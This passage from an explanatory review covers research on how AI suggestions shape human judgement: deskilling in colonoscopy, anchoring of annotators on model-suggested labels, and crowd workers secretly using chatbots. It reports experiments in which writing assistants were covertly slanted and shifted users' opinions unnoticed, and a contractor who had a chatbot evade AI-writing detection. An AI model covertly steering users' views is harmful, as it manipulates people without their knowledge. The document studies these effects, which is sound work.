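The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp were 7 per cent lower than before, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. A lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely for these six doctors, although that estimate was imprecise and used a different measure. The AI had made no clear difference to the experienced group while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Several of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase (one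 did only 14), and more than a year of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest why the two results might differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations during the period when they did others unaided, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any deskilling might therefore fade once people work without AI for a while. If so, an annotation project that alternated assisted and unassisted batches would get worse unassisted labels than one that gave its annotators a long break from AI.

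A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms, and matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving in their unaided examinations, and those who had detected fewer showed no significant change. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. However, the centre had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the doctors studied might have improved more without it.

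*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The Norwegian and Japanese results make it less likely that the Polish figure describes a general effect. None of the three studies reports which adenomas the doctors missed, so they can't show whether the doctors' errors had become more like the AI's.

### Opinions after the suggestions stop

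Questions about tissue samples and bowel growths have right answers, but many of the judgements that developers collect do not. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI can change people's opinions. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them.

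The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to explain to half of its users why social media is good, and to the other half why it is bad. A separate group of 500 people then judged each sentence of the finished posts without help from the model. Users of either version were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Yet on average, these users wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant.

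After the writing task, participants answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written alone, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant had favoured social media. Opinion shifted by 0.22 standard deviations in the group with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 in the opposite direction in the group with the critical one. These shifts were less than half as large as those in the posts, so the assistant's influence on what people wrote carried over only partly into their stated opinions.

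This is carry-over, because people gave the survey answers unaided, but it is a narrow form. They had just written at least five sentences on the question they were answering, and the whole task took about six minutes on average. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may have inferred their opinion from their own behaviour, concluding that they must think social media is good because they had just argued that it is. If that is right, anything else that led them to write the same sentences might have had a similar effect. The experiment does not show whether the opinion lasted until the next day, or whether it would affect judgements on a related topic.

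Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. They are therefore less likely to have changed their answers to please the researchers, although about 14 per cent guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

A larger study by some of the same researchers found the effect again. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026. Its topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's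 position, even though many people already have views on these issues.

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. In Vicente and Matute's later experiments, however, a general warning did reduce the influence of the AI's errors. This may be because someone warned about a diagnostic AI can look at the cells again and apply the rule, while someone warned about a slanted argument has no comparable check and may still find it persuasive. Raters who judge whether a chatbot's reply is warm or well balanced are closer to the second situation.

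### When people learn from the AI

Carry-over can also improve judgement. The novices in He and colleagues' study diagnosed lung cancer better on their own after a round with AI help, and Glickman and Sharot's participants estimated movement more accurately after working with an accurate algorithm.

Evidence from the game of Go covers a much longer period. In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The study used a Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two estimates meant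 a better human move.

Professional players made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more novel moves, meaning moves not played in the same position in earlier recorded games, and novel moves came to be associated with higher quality. Players do not have a program's help during professional games, so the improvement carried over to decisions they made on their own.

Like the Polish study, this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in training could have contributed. Its baseline covers more than six decades instead of three months, which makes it easier to distinguish a new development from an old trend or a short-term fluctuation. Another difficulty is that a program scored the moves, so a player who memorised the openings that programs rate highly would score well without understanding them. The scores are still a good guide to which moves win, because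 these programs beat every human player.

For training data, players' independence from one another matters more than the novelty of their moves, and the rise in novelty does not show that players have become more independent. Dozens of professionals can learn a move that is new to human play from the same program in the same month.

Feedback may explain much of the difference between Go and the cases in which advice did harm. Go players see who won, and afterwards they can use a program to find the move at which their chances fell. Vicente and Matute's participants apparently received no such correction, so they could not use results to choose between the rule and the AI's advice. Endoscopists learn from laboratory tests whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, but they ordinarily don't learn about the adenomas they missed unless a later examination or a cancer reveals them.

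The quality of the adviser matters too, but average accuracy is a poor measure of it. Vicente and Matute's AI was right on 50 of 60 samples in the first two experiments, but all ten errors concerned the same mixture, so people could learn a consistent wrong rule. Ten random errors would have been harder to learn, as Glickman and Sharot found when they compared a biased algorithm with a noisy one. A Go program also has weaknesses, but it is so much stronger than its students that they usually improve by moving towards its judgement.

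Unaided practice is the third likely factor, and the evidence for it is the most mixed. Go professionals compete without help and have strong reasons to keep their unaided skill. In the Japanese hospital, unaided examinations continued alongside assisted ones and detection did not decline, but the Polish centres had a similar arrangement and reported a decline. None of these studies varied feedback, the adviser's quality and practice separately, so the relative importance of the three factors is unknown.

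None of the researchers trained a model on people's altered judgements either. Judging by Vicente and Matute's figures, the result could depend heavily on the type of item. As in the face experiment, a classifier tends to give each kind of sample its most common label. After working with the AI, people in Experiment 3 still labelled 67 per cent of the 40/60 samples correctly on their own, so an ideal classifier trained on those labels would get all such samples right, and the AI's original error would disappear. With the evenly split samples in Experiment 2, the classifier would instead amplify the AI's influence. People who had never used the AI called 43 per cent of these samples positive, and those who had used it called 58 per cent positive, so a classifier trained on the first group's labels would call none of them positive, and one trained on the second group's labels would call all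 of them positive.

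## Annotators who are shown a language model's suggested labels

Many annotation tools show a model's label for each item and ask a person to check it. This encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how much these suggestions change a crowd's labels and how those changes affect the statistics that developers and researchers calculate from the labels.

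### Tagging conversations about vaccines

In 2022, New Yorkers met in small groups to talk about the pandemic and how they had decided whether to get vaccinated. Schroeder and colleagues took 200 excerpts from the recordings. Five annotators recruited online read each excerpt and ticked every theme that applied, from a list of 20 such as "Family & Friends" and "Basing decisions on data". A theme counted if at least three of the five ticked it.

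One group worked without help. Three other groups saw tags that GPT-4 had chosen for the excerpt, shown in a list headed "Suggested tags", in the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as highlighted options on the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's tags that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
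| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

All five agreed most often when the form highlighted the tags. A plain list, which left annotators to find and tick each theme themselves, still brought the majority's overlap with GPT-4 above 80 per cent. Annotators found the tags about equally helpful whether or not the heading mentioned AI, but in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people followed advice more often when they believed it came from an AI. Some annotators who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that the tags came from an AI.

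The jump from 40 to more than 80 per cent overstates how far individual annotators moved, because a majority vote magnifies a change that all the voters share. If five annotators each tick a tag 45 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will tick it 41 per cent of the time. If seeing it suggested raises the individual figure to 70 per cent, the majority figure rises to 84 per cent. The real annotators were unanimous more often than this model predicts, probably because some tags fitted their excerpts much more obviously than others. The magnification still matters in practice, because a majority vote can outweigh one swayed annotator but offers no protection when all five have seen the same suggestion.

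Annotators without suggestions spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, and those with GPT-4's tags spent 66 to 79 seconds, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted annotators felt more confident and reported understanding the task better.

Each annotator also answered two comprehension checks. These used excerpts and themes that almost everyone had agreed on in an earlier test. Annotators failed 11.6 per cent of the checks overall, and the failure rate did not differ significantly between groups. Two easy questions per person are a weak test, but the result suggests that people can pay attention to a text and still adopt the model's suggested labels.

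### The same model with a higher score

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the human reference confirms, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model also gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Schroeder and colleagues calculated F1 for each of the 20 themes. GPT-4 averaged .47 against the unassisted majority labels and .79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions in a list. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from .44 to .79 when the labels came from annotators who had seen Llama's own suggestions.

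Neither .47 nor .79 is necessarily the right score for GPT-4. Unaided annotators had only low or medium agreement with one another, and someone considering 20 themes for every excerpt will probably miss some that apply. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have corrected such oversights. The experiment shows that the reference labels moved towards GPT-4's, but it has no independent standard to separate good corrections from errors that the annotators copied.

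The annotators ticked "Basing decisions on data" for 4 of the 200 excerpts when they worked alone, but for 19 when they saw GPT-4's list. A health department that counted themes to learn why people got vaccinated could reach a different conclusion about how much evidence mattered, depending on which labels it used. A developer who trained a classifier on the assisted labels would give it nearly five times as many examples of this theme. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a model may use a different concept from the one people have in mind. It might, for instance, count any mention of a news report as "data". The next model would then learn the broader concept from the assisted labels, under the same name.

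Testing a different model from the one that made the suggestions would probably not remove the distortion. Llama's labels had an average F1 of .62 when scored against GPT-4's, and the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted annotators. Reference labels that have shifted towards GPT-4's are therefore likely to favour Llama as well.

Some developers build their references this way. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for evaluating AI applications in which one language model, the judge, grades the answers of another. Human reviewers see the judge's proposed labels and decide on the final ones, which the system uses to test whether judges agree with people well enough to grade answers automatically. To keep reviewers from just approving the judge's labels, the system makes them choose from the full set of options. When annotators in the vaccine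 experiment saw a list, they also had to tick each theme themselves, but they still followed the suggestions. So a judge whose labels the reviewers have seen could pass the test partly because it influenced them.

Reference answers produced with an older model can also make a newer model look worse than it is. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examines a public test of whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. The test's creators had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note and a script to calculate the answer. Ye and colleagues had a newer model recalculate the scores five times without seeing the original answers, and counted a result if at least four runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27 per cent of the original answers were wrong or impossible to calculate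 from the notes. Among 50 cases chosen because the old and new answers disagreed strongly, physicians agreed with the new answer 74 per cent of the time and with the old one 20 per cent of the time. The original answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points, because the models' correct answers were marked wrong where GPT-4 had been mistaken.

The same study gives unusually direct evidence on the last step of the feedback loop, in which a dataset changes a model. Ye and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether their rewards were based on the original answers or the recalculated ones. The model trained with the recalculated answers was right 13.5 percentage points more often on cases that physicians had labelled. GPT-4's mistakes had entered the labels through an automated process, not through annotators who had seen its suggestions. The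 experiment therefore shows how much such mistakes in training data can harm a model, but not how many of them a human check would miss.

### When agreement stops being evidence

When five people independently tick "Mistrust or Skepticism", the speaker probably sounded mistrustful. But if all five first saw the same suggested tag, they may have agreed because of the tag, and the agreement looks the same in the dataset in both cases.

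*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that annotators' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement, provided that whenever one annotator is right, the others are at least as likely to be right as they usually are. The average agreement covers all pairs and counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves. If it is 64 per cent, average accuracy is at most 80 per cent. Low agreement therefore proves that some labels are wrong, but a model's suggestions can raise agreement, and with it the limit on accuracy, without making the labels more accurate.

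Shared errors also reduce the value of having several annotators. Suppose *n* annotators make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two annotators' errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all make the same errors. The variance of one annotator's error is σ², and the variance of the group's average error is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

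With fully independent annotators, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of annotators, the number of independent annotators who would carry as much information as the real group:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If suggestions raised the correlation *r* from 0.1 to 0.5, a project paying five annotators would go from getting as much information as 3.6 independent annotators would provide to getting only as much as 1.7 would. Schroeder and colleagues did not measure *r*, and they could not have distinguished shared errors from shared insight without knowing the right answers.

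Hiring more people helps very little, because the effective number of independent annotators approaches 1/*r* as the group grows, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that even a thousand annotators with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) reached the same limit for groups of automatic classifiers.

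The effective number describes how much a group's average varies by chance, and it can make the situation look better than it is. *Odds Law* also proves that the majority of a very large group gets an item wrong whenever a shared influence makes each member more likely to be wrong than right about it. Suppose a bad suggestion gives each annotator a 60 per cent chance of making a particular mistake. The majority in a group of five will then make it 68 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 25 about 85 per cent of the time. If each annotator's chance were only 40 per cent, the larger group would make the mistake less often than the smaller one. Whether more annotators help therefore depends on how likely the model's worst suggestions are to mislead each annotator, which a project cannot find out from its average accuracy.

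### Experts who kept a model's topics

The annotators in the vaccine experiment were not specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggested labels more. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied four experts on international policy, who first had to decide which topics came up in a set of interviews about India's AI policy.

Two of the experts worked without GPT-4. They found 14 and 21 topics and combined them into a list of 27. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, along with transcripts it had labelled. They found 14 and 12 topics and combined them into a list of 12. They mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own.

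All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear on GPT-4's list in any form. One was "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts firmly defended when they discussed the final list. On average, each of the five applied to only about 7 per cent of the material. An adviser can shape a dataset before labelling begins. If all four experts had started from GPT-4's list, these five topics might never have become categories for later annotators to use.

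In the second stage, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two more transcripts, one unaided and one with GPT-4's labels as suggestions. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged .44 for unaided experts and .72 for those shown suggestions. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured precision from 44 to 71 per cent and its recall from 58 to 80 per cent. These averages correspond to a rise in F1 from about .50 to .75, close to the increase in the vaccine experiment.

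Choi and colleagues' study is very small. They report an extremely low p-value, but their test treats each paragraph as a separate observation, even though four people produced all the labels. The consistency of the result is more convincing. Agreement with GPT-4 was higher with its suggestions than without them for each of the four experts and on each of the four transcripts.

Unlike the crowd, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. Choi and colleagues left out one expert who had been interrupted. Checking plausible labels may save time because experts no longer have to search through 20 topics for each paragraph of an hour-long interview. They may also think less about each paragraph. The study cannot separate these two effects, and paying by the item would reward both.

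### The labels that annotators no longer add

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 clinicians on a task in which most answers were clearly right or wrong, unlike the policy experts' task. The clinicians, who were recent medical graduates and senior medical students, read hospital notes, marked every medical term and linked each one to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The software, which was simpler than a language model, suggested an entry wherever the text exactly matched a term in the vocabulary. The researchers also added some wrong suggestions.

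The clinicians corrected most of the mistakes they saw. When the software had marked a real term but linked it to the wrong entry, the typical clinician accepted the error 17 per cent of the time. Clinicians who also saw marks on text that should not have been marked kept a third of those marks. Different clinicians often accepted the same errors. For example, ten accepted a link from a patient's persistent cough to "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance.

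Suggestions had a larger effect on the terms the software had left unmarked. The table compares how many terms clinicians marked with and without suggestions.

| Terms in the notes | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly suggested by the software | over 99% | 89% |
| Not suggested | 58% | 74% |
| Not suggested, compound terms only | 31% | 64% |

Only three clinicians worked without suggestions in this part of the study, so the right-hand column is imprecise. But Levy and colleagues also compared the clinicians with their own performance in an earlier session without suggestions. Of the terms that the software would have missed, the share that clinicians marked fell by 12 percentage points among those who now received suggestions and rose by 4 points among those who still worked without them.

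The clinicians did not notice the change. In a survey, all of them said that the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining terms. One wrote that they had "made sure to double check" for unmarked parts, although the share of unmarked terms this person found had fallen from 63 to 37 per cent. Skill did not prevent clinicians from accepting wrong entries either. The one who accepted the most, 58 per cent, had been more accurate than average in the earlier session.

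A developer could easily miss the problem, because the suggestions made the dataset more complete overall. In the study, the software suggested 76 of every 100 terms. At the rates in the table, assisted clinicians would mark about 75 of those 76 terms and 14 of the other 24, or 89 in all. Unassisted clinicians would mark about 68 and 18, or 86 in all. The assisted labels would include three more terms overall but four fewer of the terms the software missed, which are the ones a new model could learn the most from.

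Omissions are also harder to repair than wrong labels, because a second annotator can see and question a wrong label but must reread the whole note to find a missing one. Training usually treats unlabeled text as text that needs no label, so each omission teaches the next model to leave similar terms unlabeled. That model then fails to suggest those terms to the next annotators, who may miss them for the same reason.

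The figures for compound terms, such as "RV thrombus" (a blood clot in the heart's right ventricle), show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model can recognise compound terms but cannot predict which of them annotators will mark, and always chooses the more common label, like the ideal classifier in the tissue example. It would mark all of these terms after training on notes in which clinicians had marked 64 per cent of them, but none if the clinicians had marked 31 per cent. A real model would fall somewhere in between. Levy and colleagues warn of this loop but did not train a model on their clinicians' labels.

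Warnings about uncertain suggestions do not solve the problem, because they too direct attention to what the model has noticed. In Levy and colleagues' study, marking suggestions as high or low confidence had no visible effect. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) had more success with visual cues. The cues showed reviewers of labelled images where a model was unsure of an object's position, and they helped mainly where the model's predictions were least reliable. But the paper warns that reviewers may stop inspecting the parts without a cue, where a confident model can also be wrong.

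### Trained annotators who rewrote the suggestions

Suggestions do not always make labels more uniform. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) had five trained annotators label words in Brazilian television news with "frames", the types of scene that words call to mind. "Buy" and "sell", for instance, present the same transaction from two perspectives. The annotators first labelled sentences from scratch, then corrected labels that a model had proposed for other sentences.

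The annotators accepted only 7 per cent of the model's proposed annotations unchanged, deleted 20 per cent and revised most of the rest. The corrected documents contained an average of 81 different frames, compared with 68 in documents people labelled alone and 53 in the model's own output, so assistance increased variety on this measure.

Part of the increase arose because annotators left far fewer sentences without any frame when they started from the model's suggestions. Working alone, they had left some blank, including 17 of the 20 in one document. The number of different frames per sentence was almost the same with assistance (3.7) as without it (3.8). Because each version of a sentence had only one annotator, the study measured the variety of labels in a text, not whether several annotators would make the same errors. It does show that trained people who often find a model's proposals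 inadequate will not simply adopt them.

Even these annotators, who were otherwise very critical of the model's suggestions, seem to have copied some of its omissions. Each frame has elements that a complete annotation must include, such as the person who moves in a scene of motion. The model supplied 34 per cent of these elements and was especially likely to omit those that the sentence only implied. People working alone supplied 96 per cent, and people correcting the model supplied 91 per cent. Belcavello and colleagues consider this drop minor and suggest that the model's proposals may have caused it, which would resemble what happened to the clinicians.

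### Tasks in which annotators can check the answer

Suggestions are most useful when an annotator can quickly check them against the facts. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* tested language models that extract details from patients' records for a research database. People who reviewed the extracted details worked faster than people who searched the records by hand, and were at least as accurate. Their advantage in accuracy was clearest for details that are easy to overlook, such as a family history of cancer. Someone searching many notes may stop at the first plausible entry or miss the detail.

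Here the suggestions reduced omissions, whereas they increased them among the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study, probably because the database has a fixed list of fields. A reviewer who sees an empty field for family history knows to look for one, but a clinician marking terms in a hospital note has no similar cue that a term is still unmarked. A project can therefore use suggestions more safely if its form has a field for every item that matters. The vaccine experiment shows that this is not enough when labeling requires interpretation, since its form also listed every theme.

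*Digital Registrar* tested directly for anchoring in a similar task. Two pathologists filled in structured records from cancer reports by editing a language model's drafts, and reached a kappa of 0.84 with each other. They then labelled 196 of the cases again without the drafts. Across 93 comparisons, kappa changed by an average of only 0.015, and in 72 of them it did not change. This is good evidence that the drafts did not create the high agreement, but weaker evidence that they had no influence, because the pathologists had already seen these cases and may have remembered some of their answers. Kappa can also stay the same when the answers change.

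A randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that doctors had copied an AI's assessments. Some of the doctors received a chatbot's report on each patient before the consultation. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of doctors who received no report. The doctors could question and examine the patients, so the AI was not their only source of information. The test would also miss an influence that affected only a few diagnoses.

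How much time suggestions save depends on the task. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), people who labelled opinions in short texts took 24 seconds per example with suggestions and 35 without. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports a 65 per cent time saving when a model labelled first and people checked its work. It recommends this method for categories that depend on explicit words, such as expressions of time, but advises much closer human supervision for fine distinctions, such as whether a character is pursuing a goal or merely attempting something. Among these studies, suggestions saved the least time where people most needed to correct them. Belcavello and colleagues' annotators, whose task consisted almost entirely of fine distinctions, saved only about 2 of 15 minutes per sentence.

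Model suggestions can also help annotators find errors that people made earlier. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's labels only after giving their own, and the model correctly identified some examples that people had missed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used models to find doubtful labels in a test of whether software can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. People then chose the final labels, though they could see the models' preferred meanings highlighted. The paper says a second review without the highlighting could measure any remaining anchoring.

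The same paper offers evidence that model corrections can improve the next model. Its researchers trained conventional software on labels that language models had revised, which differed from the original human labels in 21 per cent of cases. The software then did better on older test sets that none of these language models had helped to label. If it had learned to imitate the models' mistakes, its agreement with the human labels in those test sets should have fallen. A test like this would not work for Schroeder and colleagues' assisted labels, because the only unassisted labels in the comparison came from a crowd whose members often disagreed with one another.

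## Paid annotators who consult chatbots on their own

In the annotation projects described so far, the organisers supplied the suggestions, so they knew which labels were assisted. When an annotator opens a chatbot in another window, the organiser sees only the finished answer and files it as human work. Anyone who wants to know how often this happens has to infer it from the answers, records of how they were typed, or what annotators admit.

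### An early estimate from 46 summaries

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model for a summarisation task. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. An earlier study had used the same task to learn how people lose and distort information as they pass it on, which requires summaries written by humans.

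Ready-made detectors did poorly on these texts. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on 128 human summaries from the earlier study, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. In tests it distinguished human from ChatGPT text with 99 per cent accuracy, or 97 per cent when the summaries were of abstracts it had not seen in training.

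The classifier gives each text a probability of coming from ChatGPT and flags those above a chosen cut-off. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and the researchers kept 46 after removing duplicates. The classifier flagged 21 of these (46 per cent) at a cut-off of 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) at a stricter cut-off of 98 per cent. The well-known range of 33 to 46 per cent therefore reflects only the choice of cut-off. The small sample adds much more uncertainty, since a single summary moves the estimate by 2 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 20 to 45 per cent for the lower figure and from 31 to 61 per cent for the higher.

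A script on the task page also recorded every keystroke and paste. The classifier never received this record, so the researchers could use it as a separate check. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often from the abstract. But 13 of those 41 summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, and the classifier had flagged 10 of the 13. The pasted text must have come from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot.

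Workers had typed the other five summaries entirely by hand, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is only weak evidence that it rarely mislabels human writing, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45 per cent of human texts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of labelling all five correctly. The tests on the older human summaries are better evidence, provided that people still wrote in the same way in 2023.

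Both methods test for text that a chatbot produced. A worker who asked ChatGPT to explain the abstract and then wrote the summary themselves would count as unaided, even if the explanation had shaped every sentence.

### Requests and barriers

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific without mentioning AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated chatbot use in three ways, with results between 33 and 35 per cent. Later that month they randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine combinations of requests and barriers, about 80 to each. Some workers were asked to use their own words, and others were told directly not to use a language model. For some, the page showed the abstract as an image or blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimates of chatbot use.

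| Request | No barrier | Abstract as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Across the two experiments, chatbot use was about 30 per cent when annotators faced neither a request to avoid it nor a barrier. A direct request combined with either barrier reduced use by a little over 40 per cent, which the researchers describe as about half. The gentler request had no clear effect on the classifier's estimates.

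The barriers may have worked better than the table suggests. In the first Prolific experiment, the classifier flagged 55 per cent of summaries by workers who had copied text, but also 9 per cent of summaries by workers who had copied nothing. Some of the workers in the second group may have retyped a chatbot's answer, but others may have written every word themselves. Similar false alarms could account for part of the remaining 16 per cent.

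The researchers also asked workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. Without any barrier, a direct request not to use it cut the share who admitted use from 15.8 to 3.0 per cent, while the classifier's estimate fell by less than 4 points. So the request may have changed what workers admitted more than what they did, although admissions did not fall consistently when there was also a barrier. The evidence of use was especially strong for 31 workers, who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted using it.

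A ban can therefore make the remaining chatbot use harder to detect. Blocking copy and paste can too, because it removes one of the best clues. Veselovsky and colleagues also pointed out that software could already read images and respond to selected text without copying, so the barriers and estimates from 2023 can't be relied on for later years.

The assisted summaries were good, keeping 40 per cent of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, compared with 31 per cent for the others. In the earlier study, this measure had closely matched people's ratings of quality. The assisted summaries also scored higher on a measure of similarity to one another, at 45.6 against 27.1 for the rest. Part of the difference in similarity comes from the method, because a classifier that has learned ChatGPT's style will pick out texts that share it.

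Among summaries the classifier labelled human-written, those from workers the researchers had directly asked not to use a model kept 6.2 per cent fewer keywords. Undetected chatbot text is unlikely to explain this, because the request did not reduce chatbot use nearly enough to remove so many keywords. The request may have discouraged workers or made them avoid the abstract's own terms. The result may also be due to chance, since it was the only significant one among eight such comparisons and would narrowly fail a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

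A researcher who studies how people summarise cannot use the assisted texts, even if they keep many keywords. A developer who needs training text has a harder choice, because quality and variety are both valuable. These experiments show a chatbot's output entering a dataset, which is the third link of the loop, but no one trained a model on the summaries to test whether the retained keywords or the similarity between summaries mattered more.

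### What researchers reported in 2025 and 2026

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those researchers had seen workers use language models.

This figure is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the 2023 estimates, which are shares of answers. A researcher who found one suspicious text among thousands counts the same as one who threw away half a dataset. The figure could be too high, because people who have had the problem are more likely to fill in a survey about it. It could also be too low, because many researchers may not have looked or may have been fooled. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60 per cent had noticed such use, perhaps because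 they had run more studies.

Self-reports give a more direct figure. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers in the new survey admitted using generative AI to answer parts of it.

Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. Two-thirds of those 31 had warned workers, and about a third had disabled copy and paste. Of the ten who had expected the problem but done nothing, half said they did not know what to do. The table shows what the 44 did once they suspected workers had used a model. They could give more than one answer.

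| Action | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| Excluded the suspect answers | 57% |
| Kept them with a label | 27% |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 25% |
| Kept them like any other answer | 14% |
| Rejected the worker's submission | 39% |
| Blocked the worker | 39% |
| Withheld payment | 16% |
| Took no action against the worker | 30% |

The 14 per cent are six researchers who knowingly let such text into their data unmarked. Undetected text also enters unmarked, and no one can count it. Of the 100 experienced researchers, 38 aimed to collect data for training models, but the survey doesn't show how many of the six were among them.

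Of the 120 respondents who answered a question about acceptable chatbot use, only 14 said it was never acceptable, while 61 accepted it for some purposes, most often correcting grammar. Which uses are acceptable depends on the purpose of the study. If a study asks people to describe a personal experience, a chatbot can fix the spelling without changing the experience described, but having it write the account defeats the purpose of asking a person.

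### Contractors who train commercial chatbots

Commercial projects are closer to the feedback loop than academic surveys, but the evidence about them is mostly testimony. In June 2026 *New Scientist* published interviews with annotators, which HuffPost Greece summarised. A woman identified as Alice said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against chatbots and tried to catch people using them, but she did not think the companies could stop it. She told her chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, and said "it's only the sloppiest of users that get caught".

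A man going by the name Bob used AI against the rules on Outlier, an annotation platform, and was then promoted to a job looking for others who did the same. Monitoring software took screenshots of workers' screens at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab or desktop folders with incriminating names. Bob said managers' attitudes to AI use ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

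One of the contractors interviewed for Cox's September report on the dismissals from OpenAI's projects said that people use AI "all the time" and that projects let people go for it all the time. Another admitted using it and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

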